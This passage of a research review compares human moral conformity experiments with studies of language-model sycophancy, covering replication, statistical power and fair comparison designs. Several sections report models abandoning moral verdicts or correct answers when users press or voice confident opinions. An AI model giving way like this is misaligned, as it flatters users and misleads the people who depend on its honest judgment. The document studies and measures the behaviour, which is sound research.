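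Some direct evidence also shows that ambiguity matters. In one experiment on widely shared moral norms, participants often gave the group's answer even when it was plainly wrong by ordinary standards, and they did so more on the more ambiguous issues. Most of them then agreed with the answer privately and reinterpreted their general values to match. The Japanese participants who had found the decision difficult were also more likely to give way to ChatGPT's counterarguments.

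The Zoom experiment, however, does not fit the model. Nobody who answered alone accepted killing the healthy patient, so almost everyone should have been far from the line, but 15% accepted it after hearing the confederates. A push of about 0.35 standard deviations is enough to explain the average change on the four dilemmas where the confederates said no. The dialysis case, where acceptance rose from 5% to 23%, needs a push of about 0.9, and the two cases that nobody accepted alone need an even larger one. Some participants probably said yes to fit in, no matter how sure they were that the answer was no. Ambiguity should matter most when people treat the group's answers as evidence, and less when they are trying not to stand out.

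Researchers often judge a question's ambiguity by how evenly people's answers divide, which doesn't measure how unsure each person is. Half of the population may be certain that abortion is wrong and the other half certain that it isn't. In the model, both halves would then be far from the line, and group pressure would change few verdicts. To find out which kind of ambiguity matters, an experimenter would have to ask people how sure they are before they hear the group's answers, then compare confident and hesitant people on the same question.

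## Which findings replicate

Psychologists who repeat a published experiment often fail to get the same result. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and got a statistically significant result in the same direction for about half of them. Most of the research on moral conformity dates from those years or later, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to replicate better. Anyone who wants a human baseline for language models needs to know which findings would replicate and whether the rates of conformity would stay about the same.

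### What counts as a replication

Tyner and colleagues count any test of the same research question with independent evidence as a replication, which includes both close and varied replications. In a close replication, researchers repeat the original procedure with the original materials on new people. A different result suggests that the first was a fluke or depended on who took part. In a varied replication, researchers change something, such as the country or the dilemmas. If the effect still appears, it is more general than the original experiment could show. If it doesn't, researchers can't tell whether the original was wrong or the change mattered.

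A new study that happens to find a similar result is weaker evidence for an earlier finding than a deliberate replication. If the result had been different, the researchers would probably have reported it as a new finding, not a failed replication. Such studies can therefore support an earlier finding but rarely count against it.

Whether a finding replicates can depend heavily on the study materials. A poster by Viganola (2019) reports tests of five psychological hypotheses, some of them about moral judgment. All five held up with the original materials, but only two had fairly consistent support with new ones. Of the 13 results listed for a hypothesis about awareness of prejudice, seven significantly supported it and five significantly contradicted it.

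Researchers have closely replicated Asch's experiment in Switzerland and Bosnia. The moral experiments in which participants heard a group don't appear to have close replications. The closest is a study by Hennig and colleagues, who reused Bostyn and Roets's ten dilemmas and again found that deontological majorities had more influence than utilitarian ones. Studies with other dilemmas mostly haven't found this asymmetry. The hypotheses on the poster also replicated with the original materials but not reliably with new ones.

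The best evidence that moral conformity itself replicates is the Russian video-call experiment, which Fedorov and Steshova call a "divergent replication" of the Polish one. They changed both the country and the dilemmas and still found an effect. The other experiments are new studies with similar results.

Some of these studies also share authors, so they are not fully independent. Fedorov is an author of the divergent replication and of several other Russian studies, including *Moral Conformity under Different Forms of Virtual Pressure*, which was funded by the same grant. Bostyn is an author of both the asymmetry paper and the Polish video-call study. Researchers who work together tend to use the same materials and ways of analysing data, so they may make the same mistakes. But separate teams in the Netherlands and the United States also found that people moved towards a group's moral opinion,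 so one team's mistakes can't explain all the findings.

### What the replication databases record

The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT) runs a replication atlas that, according to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, covers more than 4,400 findings. The atlas lists both replications of Asch's experiment but very little about moral conformity.

Bostyn and Roets reported their asymmetry in *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, but it is not among the 32 studies on the FORRT atlas's page for that journal. That list may be missing a few studies, since another page counts 35. Kundu and Cummins, Kelly and colleagues, and Aramovich and colleagues all published in *Social Influence*, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues in *Current Psychology*, and Lisciandra and colleagues in the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology*. The atlas can hold at most two findings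 from each of these three journals, because none of them appears on its *Browse by journal* page, which lists journals with at least three findings.

A missing record in FORRT's replication database is not evidence that a finding failed. *Did you know this study was replicated?*, by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, who work on the database, explains that they have mostly looked for self-described replications and that the result is "neither comprehensive nor representative". For example, FORRT's *Pushing moral buttons* covers a 2009 paper by Greene and colleagues on why people object to pushing a man off a footbridge. It lists one replication, with a mixed outcome, but omits a far larger one in 45 countries.

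The recorded outcomes are also hard to interpret. Of the 32 studies on the page for Bostyn and Roets's journal, 15 have a recorded replication outcome. Ten failed, three were mixed and two succeeded. The true success rate for the journal's papers could be much higher, because researchers often choose to repeat studies they already doubt.

Two claims about what sways people have been retested, and neither replicated. Lee and colleagues reported that being watched makes people's judgments more deontological, a finding retested in the same programme as the 164 papers. The other claim, in FORRT's *Determined to conform*, is that people conform more if an experimenter weakens their belief in free will. These failures suggest caution about any single study that reports that some condition makes people easier to influence, but they don't cast doubt on conformity itself.

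### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment can also miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues calculated that 50 people in each condition would give them at least 80% power to detect a shift of 15 percentage points. Whether 50 is enough depends on how many people say yes when they are alone.

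Let *p*₁ be the share who say yes alone and *p*₂ the share who say yes after hearing the group. For a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Together they give 6.18. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two shares vary by chance. This variation is greatest when people are evenly divided and zero when everybody gives the same answer.

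If nobody says yes when alone and 15% say yes after hearing the group, *n* is 6.18 × 0.1275 / 0.0225, or about 35. If the share saying yes falls from 70% to 55%, *n* is 6.18 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 126. Fifty people per condition are therefore more than enough to detect the first shift but far too few to detect the second.

The table applies the formula to the eight Zoom dilemmas. The third column assumes a shift of 15 points. The fourth assumes that, on every dilemma, the group changes 17% of the answers it could change, which was the average in the experiment. The experiment had 60 people in each condition.

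| Dilemma | Yes, alone | Needed for a 15-point shift | Needed if 17% of opponents change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient; daughter | 0% | 35 | 30 | Yes, both |
| Dialysis | 5% | 57 | 51 | Yes |
| Tyrant | 60% | 117 | 617 | No |
| Dying sailor | 68% | 128 | 214 | No |
| Coma patient | 70% | 126 | 198 | No |
| Torture | 77% | 113 | 147 | No |
| Bomb | 78% | 111 | 141 | Yes |

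Sixty people were enough to reliably detect the group's influence in three of the eight dilemmas, and all three gave significant results. Of the other five, only the bomb case did. We would expect roughly this pattern if the group had been equally persuasive on all eight. The tyrant case would have needed ten times as many people because most participants already agreed with the confederates.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 60 people in each condition, if 42 say yes when alone, the test Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues used requires at least ten fewer yeses under pressure for significance, a drop of almost 17 points. If the true drop is 12 points, any significant drop will overstate it by at least about 39%. If nobody says yes when alone, five yeses under pressure are enough for significance. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues published all eight results,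 so this exaggeration doesn't bias their average. It would bias the published record if other researchers reported only the dilemmas that showed significant effects.

### Changes of plan and missing results

Preregistering an experiment means recording the plan before collecting data, so that researchers can't later pick whichever analysis looks best. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues preregistered a separate test for each of the eight dilemmas, but added the analysis that combined them (*p* = .004) afterwards. They also dropped the part of the combined model that allowed some people to say yes more often than others, because the software estimated this variation as zero. They report that removing it barely affected the results.

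A more serious problem is that the model did not account for differences in how readily participants conform. If a few people followed the confederates nearly every time, the 960 answers contain less independent evidence than the model assumes, and .004 is too low.

The registered tests avoid this problem because each test counts each participant only once. But if the effect doesn't exist and the tests are independent, eight tests at the 5% threshold have about a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. The healthy patient, daughter and dialysis cases remain significant even under a strict correction, which divides the threshold by eight, to 0.6%. The evidence that the confederates had some influence therefore doesn't depend on the later analysis.

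It's harder to allow for experiments that nobody published. Journals prefer positive results, and Tyner and colleagues estimate that 89.6% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were statistically significant. When they repeated studies, the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. If the 17% from the Zoom experiment shrank in proportion, it would be about 7%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the drop in the median partly reflects effects that may not exist, whereas moral conformity has been found in several countries.

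We can't easily check for unpublished results in this field. A common method is to see whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies with weak results went unpublished. This requires many studies that measure the same thing, and Hennig and colleagues call experiments on conformity in moral judgment "surprisingly rare". Some null results have been published. For example, Lisciandra's study found no significant effect on moral norms when students answered on screens. But null results tend to appear in papers that also report a positive result, and an experiment that found no effect at all would be harder to publish.

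### Who took part, and what they judged

Students made up the whole sample in Kundu and Cummins's experiment, in Lisciandra's and in the Polish study of character judgments. Participants in the Zoom experiment came from the public, but their average age was 26, and 87 of the 120 were Catholic. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues point out that religion could increase conformity, because religious people may care more about a group's norms, or reduce it, because they may resist a group that contradicts their faith.

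Most of the experiments come from Europe, Russia and the United States. Their results may not hold elsewhere, because conformity on the line task varies a lot between countries.

For comparison, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected data from 27,502 people for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, the 45-country replication missing from the atlas. In this preregistered study, people in Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries found a sacrifice less acceptable when someone had to use physical force on the victim. The evidence that force matters more when the victim's death is intended was strong in the West but inconclusive in the East. Nobody has tested moral conformity on anything like this scale, so we don't know which findings about it would hold across cultures.

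More than half of Bago and colleagues' participants already knew this kind of moral dilemma. With them included, the evidence for an effect of physical force was still strong in all three groups of countries, but the effect was somewhat smaller in the Southern and Eastern groups. Familiarity could matter more for conformity, because someone who has argued about the footbridge dilemma before may have a settled answer and already know that others disagree.

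The small number of dilemmas is a separate limitation that adding participants doesn't fix. Kelly and colleagues used two stories, Krügel and colleagues used only the footbridge case, and Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues used eight dilemmas. The usual tests show whether the result would hold for new people judging the same cases, but not whether it would hold for new cases.

Suppose a group's influence varies across dilemmas with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even with unlimited participants, an average over *k* randomly chosen dilemmas then has a standard error of 10/√*k* points. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way for eight dilemmas and about 14 for two. The 10-point figure is hypothetical, and the true one may well be higher. In the Polish study of character judgments, for example, the share of participants who changed their verdict on breaches of social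 norms ranged from 7% to 58%, depending on the description. Researchers also tend to pick dilemmas that worked before instead of choosing them at random.

### Grading the claims

Conformity could be real and replicate every time without anyone knowing how large the effect is. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to their replications, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the definition. A replication can count as a success because it finds a significant effect in the right direction, even if that effect is less than half the original size. This is enough for a psychologist who wants to know whether groups influence moral verdicts, but comparing people with a language model also requires knowing the size of the effect.

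The table therefore grades each claim twice, once on the strength of its evidence and once on whether its number is usable as a baseline. Evidence is "strong" if close replications by separate teams agree, "good" if a varied replication or several separate studies agree, and "weak" if there is very little of it or the studies conflict. A number is usable as a baseline if repeated measurements roughly agree on it and include a comparison without pressure.

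| Claim | Evidence that it is true | Usable number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups change judgments of lines | Strong | Roughly | Two replications found 33% and 35%, but single experiments have ranged from 0% to 60% |
| Groups change moral verdicts | Good | See next row | A varied replication and several new studies agree |
| A group changes about 17% of the moral answers it could change | Weak | Not yet | The figure comes from one experiment with eight dilemmas |
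| Anonymous counts or percentages change moral verdicts | Good | No | Several teams found effects, but they used different measures and some comparisons with no count were not significant |
| People conform less on moral questions when they don't answer aloud | Weak | No | The Dutch difference on moral norms could be chance, and the screen changed more than privacy |
| Several opponents have more influence than one | Good for lines, untested for moral verdicts | No | Very few experiments used a single opponent |
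| An expert changes more moral verdicts than an ordinary person | Untested | No | Researchers have compared experts with majorities and with AI |
| Deontological majorities have more influence than utilitarian ones | Weak | No | The result returned with the original dilemmas but mostly not with others |
| People conform more when the harm is indirect | Probably false, unless the difference is small | No | Polish and Russian experiments found no difference |
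| People yield less on questions about hurting others | Weak | No | The pattern was clear in a room but mostly disappeared in virtual reality |
| People yield less when they have a moral conviction | Weak | No | Nobody assigned convictions at random, and certainty may explain the result |

Some of these grades would be easy to improve. A close replication of the Zoom experiment would need only the published materials, four confederates and enough participants. But estimating the size of the effect takes many more people than detecting it. Suppose the true corrected rate is 17% and we want a 95% margin of error of 5 points either way on a single dilemma. This takes about 220 people in each condition if nobody says yes when answering alone, and about 1,200 if 70% do.

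A group of laboratories could run 2,400 people through video calls with four confederates, which is probably too many for one laboratory. Schweinsberg, Sun and colleagues (2015) organised 25 research groups to repeat ten experiments on moral judgment before the original results were published. If 25 groups each tested 100 people, half alone and half with confederates, each condition would have 1,250 people. The groups could also give each participant a random selection from a large set of dilemmas, which would show how much the rate of conformity depends on the dilemma.

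## Setting language models beside people

Experiments on language models rarely have small samples. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, collected 972,000 answers from nine models for about $110 in fees, whereas the 120 people in the Polish Zoom experiment gave 1,440. Researchers can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times, or rewind a conversation to just before the user objects and try a different objection. But the rates they get depend heavily on how they press the model and what they count, so we need to know both before comparing a model with people.

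### A note from the experts

Kim and Flanigan took 2,000 questions from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions labeled with expected answers, and turned each into a choice between Option A and Option B. They asked each question on its own, then again with a note above it. One version of the note claimed that "award-winning authorities and leading experts" had declared one option correct, and another claimed that respondents agreed almost unanimously. Neither gave a reason. The table shows how often the strongest notes made a model switch to the other option.

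| Model | Left an answer that matched the label | Left an answer that didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.4% | 12.4% |
| Average | 37.1% | 36.8% |

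The nine models switched 37.1% of the time on average, but few were close to that figure. Three switched 10% to 13% of the time and two switched more than two thirds of the time. All nine are now old. Kim and Flanigan didn't repeat the plain question to see how often the answer changed anyway, so the figures are raw change rates. The second prompt also didn't contain the first answer, so the models weren't going back on anything they had said in the conversation.

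Kim and Flanigan focus most on how close the two averages are. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when the note favoured the right one, and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when it favoured the wrong one. On moral questions the two rates were nearly equal, so Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish pressure that improves a moral answer from pressure that makes it worse.

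The near-equal switching rates are what chance would give. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. If a model switches 37% of its answers under pressure, and we divide all its answers into two groups at random, it will have switched about 37% of each group. Dividing them by a label that the model matches half the time has the same effect, so the near-equal rates don't show whether the models can recognise a better moral answer.

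The low match is suspicious. Kim and Flanigan also looked separately at the questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, and their counts imply that the models matched the label just 51% of the time. If the labels reflect ordinary moral opinion and the models were judging the cases, they should have matched the labels more often when most of them agreed. A shared preference for one option letter could explain the low match. The label was A on half the questions, so a model that always picked A would match it half the time. If so, the switches may reflect a habit of picking letters more than moral judgment.

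The contrast with factual questions is also shaky. Three of the nine models were more likely to abandon a right factual answer than to correct a wrong one. Models are presumably less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so the wrong ones would be easier to overturn even if a model did not distinguish correct notes from incorrect ones.

### Newer models

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short first-person accounts from the same collection. In one, the narrator poured water on a man's open wound to clean it. Each model first judged the act wrong or acceptable. The experimenters then replayed the conversation with one added line from the user and asked for a final answer. The control removed only that line, and every reported effect subtracts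 the changes of answer that occurred without it.

In one condition, the user claimed to have thought about the question and to be "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict. This raised the share of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 26 for Claude Sonnet 5, 13 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0 for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested later, changed 2 of 24,000 replayed answers across all conditions. So some newer models hardly ever change a moral verdict under this kind of pressure.

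The models ranked differently when the user said "I don't think your answer is right" without naming a verdict. Haiku 4.5 moved by 22 points and Sonnet 4.6 by 15, but GPT-5 mini moved by only 5 and Sonnet 5 by 4. Across ten of the models, the ranking when the user stated an opinion had almost no relation to the ranking when the user only disputed the answer. So it makes little sense to call one of these models more sycophantic than another without specifying what the user said.

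Huang and Zhang had also asked each model about each account 21 times beforehand. The user's opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when those answers were split than when all 21 agreed. But unanimous accounts were so common that they still contributed about half of the total effect in the three models most influenced by opinions. Sonnet 5, for example, called the first aid acceptable all 21 times, then called it "wrong" after one sentence from a confident user.

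A broader survey also suggests that newer models resist pressure better. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in scenes where a user presses for four turns, for instance by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54, begging for a false doctor's note or demanding praise for a plan to quit work and day-trade. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave in less often, with correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 in two sets of scenes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were among the models tested on the second set. Capability and release date rise together, so Parikh can't say which of them matters. The scenes aren't moral dilemmas, and Parikh decided what counted as giving in, which in one scene includes apologising for having warned a student against dropping out. Newer models aren't always more resistant, since Sonnet 5 gave in to stated opinions far more than the older Sonnet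 4.6.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models from successive points in training. Most of the models already gave way to users before the last stages of training, which many people blame for sycophancy because developers then reward answers that users like. In OLMo-3 7B, an open research model, the effect of a user's opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points when the developers added examples of instructions to the training text. Later training raised or lowered the effect, typically by about 11 points.

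The last stages of training largely determined which questions a model gave way on. Two models trained from the same base could give way on different questions, and the base model's results predicted neither model's well. Two models can therefore have the same average but give way on different questions.

### Distance, source and allies

Some of the conditions that affect people's conformity also affect models. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave 78 moral dilemmas with a seven-point answer scale to GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Phi-4, Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For most of the models, they could see the probability of each answer on the scale, so they could detect shifts too small to change the model's answer.

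Wang and Koch first showed each model an argument for a position at a chosen distance from its own. The models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. Wang and Koch checked that the distant arguments weren't simply worse. The pattern resembles an old finding that people tend to accept views near their own and reject remote ones.

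Wang and Koch next kept the position the same but changed who the prompt said held it. When the prompt described a position GPT-4o had not favoured as the model's own earlier answer, GPT-4o adopted it 91% of the time. The rate was 44% when the position was described as the user's and 17% when it was described as another AI's. These differences were much smaller in the five models that Wang and Koch count as newer.

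In the last study, a model discussed each dilemma with three copies of itself, which the researchers had told to argue for particular positions. When two copies disagreed with them and one agreed, the five more capable models kept their original answers, and three of the five were most confident in that situation. Asch's participants also resisted much better when they had a partner. When all three copies disagreed, the five more capable models conformed in 41.5% of trials and the two less capable models in 91.5%.

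Neither figure is comparable to a human conformity rate. Wang and Koch count a trial as conformity if the model afterwards gives its original point on the scale a probability below one half. A model that moves from 6 to 5 has conformed by this definition without changing sides, and people often make shifts that small without social pressure. The copies also gave arguments, which Asch's confederates did not.

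### Verdicts that change without pressure

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can contradict itself when asked the same thing twice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this by asking GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 2,939 quarrels from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole three times each. GPT-4.1 gave more than one verdict on 3.9% of posts, and DeepSeek did so on 13.4%.

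They then edited the posts. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Short additions meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", changed 10.8%. Retelling the quarrel from another point of view changed 24.3%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the 7.5% as mostly noise, because the models' verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of posts even without edits. But those posts were counted if any of three answers differed, while an edited post had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. When three answers split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two runs without edits would differ on roughly 3% to 9% of posts, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 the figure is 2.6%, while trivial edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts, so some of those edits must have made a difference.

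Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, estimated the noise in another way. They had models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, answer two existing sets of questions and make choices such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. Adding a short cue in favour of one option shifted the share of choices by 12 to 18 points on average, while repeating the plain questions shifted it by 1 to 2.5. The difference is good evidence that the cues worked. But the shift on repetition can't be used as a retest reversal rate, because choices that change in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

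Cues can also backfire. In the choices about whom to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. A researcher who counts only switches towards the user would miss these effects, and one who counts every change would mistake them for conformity.

### Which human figure?

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, report conformity rates for both people and models. They tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on nine tasks with correct answers, including a written version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model saw the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer, and the models adopted it 13.3% of the time on average. They give a human rate of 32% for both Asch's experiment and a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues.

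The comparison sets the models' average over nine tasks, most of them nothing like judging lines, beside figures from particular experiments on students, so it is weak evidence that models conform less than people. The models' average is also sensitive to one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed on 40.8% of trials. Without it the average is 10.8%. A correct ally greatly reduced people's errors on Asch's lines but didn't help the models if the ally belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other one, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%.

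None of the tasks was moral. Someone who wants a moral comparison could pick the 37.1% from Kim and Flanigan, but would still have to choose a human figure. The 17% from the Zoom experiment is a corrected rate for moral answers, the 32% is an error rate for judging lines, and the 43% from the Polish laboratory is a raw change rate for verdicts on people's characters. The table shows the result of each choice. For Huang and Zhang, it uses the effect of the fairly confident opinion.

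| Model result | Against 17% | Against 32% | Against 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues, average of 13.3% | Models conform less | Models conform less | Models conform less |
| Kim and Flanigan, average of 37.1% | Models conform twice as much | Models conform slightly more | Models conform slightly less |
| Kim and Flanigan, models above the human figure | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Huang and Zhang, models above the human figure | 3 of 11, one narrowly | 1 of 11 | None |

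So "models conform more than people" is true or false depending on which column we read, and each column contains a real result.

We can remove one source of disagreement between the model and human rates by correcting both for answers that would have changed without social pressure. The models' 37.1% is a raw rate, so comparing it with the corrected 17% for people is unfair to the models. If the models would have changed 3% to 9% of their answers anyway, as the Reddit data suggest, their corrected rate is 31% to 35%. If 14% to 20% of the Polish students' verdicts would have changed anyway, their corrected rate is 29% to 34%. These ranges overlap, so the gap disappears, although the models picked lettered options after reading a note and the students faced three people in a room who disagreed with them.

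A lone user may be better compared with a lone human objector. The rough extrapolation from Asch's line experiments was that one person who states a verdict without arguing would change 2% to 11% of moral answers. Six of Huang and Zhang's eleven models exceed the top of that range, so on this baseline about half look too easily swayed. But this range is the weakest of the human figures because nobody measured it directly.

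### What a fair comparison must hold equal

None of these model studies also put people under social pressure on the same moral questions. To find out whether a model conforms more than people do, an experimenter would have to keep six things the same for both.

| Hold equal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Items | One side gets more close calls, which are easier to change |
| Initial verdict | One side starts from unusual answers, which tend to change back anyway |
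| Source and wording of the pressure | People hear four peers and the model hears one user, or one sentence happens to suit a particular model |
| Answer format | A scale, a yes-or-no question and a free reply give different rates |
| No-pressure repeat | Ordinary inconsistency counts as conformity on one side only |
| Unit of analysis | Many samples of one model stand in for many people |

Researchers would mistake a model's return to its usual view for deference if their study included many initial verdicts that the model rarely gives. Huang and Zhang sometimes replayed a rare verdict that the model had given. When the user then stated the opposite opinion, nine of ten models went back to their usual answer, at rates 32 to 77 points above the control, almost regardless of the content of the user's line.

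The repeat also needs a second message, because a model may change its answer just because the conversation continued. Huang and Cai therefore used a neutral message in which the user mentions having looked at the question again. At one early point in training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned 46% of its assigned verdicts after this message and 70% after an opposing opinion. The raw rate is 70%, the difference between the two conditions is 24 points, and the corrected rate is 24/54, or 44%. All three figures are accurate, but an experimenter who reported one for people and another for models could make either group look more conformist.

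Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the prompt's format, by asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions to another part of the prompt, changed 22% to 23% of verdicts on unedited posts, about twice the effect of the sentences meant to persuade. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, pressure also pushed several models towards answering "no", whichever verdict "no" stood for. Letting a model write out its reasoning first had opposite effects in two studies. Soffer and colleagues found that it halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. In Kim and Flanigan's study, which allowed only a sentence or two of reasoning, the rate at which models abandoned moral answers that matched the label rose from 37.1% to 50.7%.

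The unit of analysis is the hardest thing to match between people and models. Suppose 100 people judge a case and split 50–50, and a model asked 100 times also splits 50–50. The people may all be certain and would give the same answers tomorrow, while the model may be answering at random, so that about half its answers would change on a second run. If so, there is far more room to sway the model than the people.

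*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) handles this well by sampling the same question repeatedly. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each filled a gap in a sentence 100 times. Each model then chose between two words, 100 times alone and 100 times with other participants who all chose the word that the model chose less often. When the model had written both words on its own, one other participant shifted its choices by 22 points and ten shifted them by 49. When the group's word was far in meaning from the model's favourite, the shift was zero. A close moral call is more like a choice between two words the model had written itself, while the wrong line in Asch's experiment is more like the word far in meaning.

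These results describe six subjects, however many times each one answered. A thousand samples from one model measure that model very precisely but don't show how models in general behave, just as questioning one student a thousand times wouldn't tell us about students in general. Some of Asch's participants never gave in, so a model that never gives in is well within the human range, even though it yields far less often than the average person. Reporting the share of people who yield less often than the model would be more informative.

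### An experiment that would settle it

A study that met the six conditions could use 60 new moral cases, so that neither the people nor the models could have met them before. Researchers would run a pilot to make sure that people nearly all agree on about 20 of the cases, lean one way on another 20 and split evenly on the rest. Both the people and the models would judge each act "wrong" or "acceptable".

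Each person judges ten randomly drawn cases in a chat window. After each verdict, the person receives a message from another participant, identified only by a number. In five of the cases, chosen at random, the sender says they have thought about the case and are fairly confident of the opposite verdict. In the other five, the sender says only that they have been looking at the same case. The person then gives a final answer. A model goes through the same session, with the same ten cases in one conversation and the same messages from a numbered participant, then repeats the session several hundred times with different cases. The experimenters should run each model both with and without written reasoning and report the two sets of results separately.

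For the analysis, sort the answers by case and initial verdict. Let *f*ⱼ be the share of final answers that changed after the objection in group *j*, and *b*ⱼ the share that changed after the neutral message. Then average them with weights *w*ⱼ that add up to 1 and are the same for people and model:

*f* = Σ *w*ⱼ*f*ⱼ and *b* = Σ *w*ⱼ*b*ⱼ

The usual correction then turns *f* and *b* into a corrected conformity rate.

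The shared weights stop a model from looking steady just because its initial verdicts were popular. If people are divided on a case and the model always answers "wrong", it is compared only with the people who also answered "wrong".

This wouldn't require a very large sample. Suppose a lone objector changes 10% of otherwise stable verdicts, people reverse another 5% unprompted, and each person's answers are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2). About 280 people would then give the human rate a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. The choice of cases adds some uncertainty about how well the result would apply to other cases. Showing where a model falls among individual people would take longer sessions, because five objections are too few to measure one person's rate.

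The experimenters should test several models from different developers and repeat the tests when new versions appear. Nobody could have learned anything useful about GPT-6 Astra from a comparison that used only GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini.

### Is the human rate the right standard?

The rate at which people change their moral judgments under pressure has advantages as a standard for models. Someone deciding whether to take a moral problem to a model or a friend may want to know which is more likely to give in. The human rate also helps show whether a model's rate is high or low, and researchers can measure the human rate without deciding which moral answers are correct.

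But people don't conform only for good reasons. Some of the Polish participants followed four strangers in approving of killing a healthy patient, and it would not be good for a model to do the same. People on the Russian video calls often said things aloud that they contradicted in private, so a model that matched their public rate would be copying behavior meant to avoid an awkward moment. And a friend who gives in affects one conversation, whereas a widely used model will tend to give in on the same questions to everyone who presses it.

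A single rate also counts every change as a failure. Suppose two models hear equal numbers of good and bad arguments. The first changes 17% of its verdicts after each kind, while the second changes 30% after good arguments and 4% after bad ones. Both have an overall rate of 17%, the same as the people on Zoom, but the second would be the better source of advice. Kim and Flanigan likewise argue that developers should aim for models that update selectively, not ones that comply less overall. Wang and Koch also want changes to depend on the strength of the reasons, not on who gives them or how many people agree.

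Researchers can already apply such a standard to questions that have a right answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pressed eight recent models to accept wrong answers. On difficult logic puzzles, the models gave in 35.5% of the time if they couldn't solve the puzzle and only 3.5% of the time if they could. Deferring to a confident user on a problem you can't solve is much easier to defend than dropping an answer you can work out. When two of the models were retested with maximum reasoning, they stopped giving in on these puzzles. An overall flip rate doesn't show whether a model is giving up wrong answers or right ones. In an arithmetic task by Huang and Zhang, a confident objection led Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones,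 mostly without showing any new working.

The best objection to judging models by their reasons is that moral questions have no answer key. Somebody has to decide which reasons are good, and that person's moral views may determine which models pass. Kim and Flanigan's labels illustrate the problem, because models match them half the time, which makes them useless for telling improvement from damage. Yang and colleagues included only five moral scenarios, so their results don't help much with this problem.

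The objection is weaker than it looks, because many moral arguments depend on facts that everyone agrees are relevant. In the case of the man with the open wound, a user could object that the water came from a stagnant pond, or that it came from a blue bottle. A model that changes its verdict for the pond but not for the bottle is responding to a good reason, whichever ethical theory is right. Researchers could write hundreds of such pairs and have people with opposing moral views check them. For disputes about values, such as the footbridge case, they could require only that arguments that people on both sides rate as equally good move an equally confident model about equally far in either direction.

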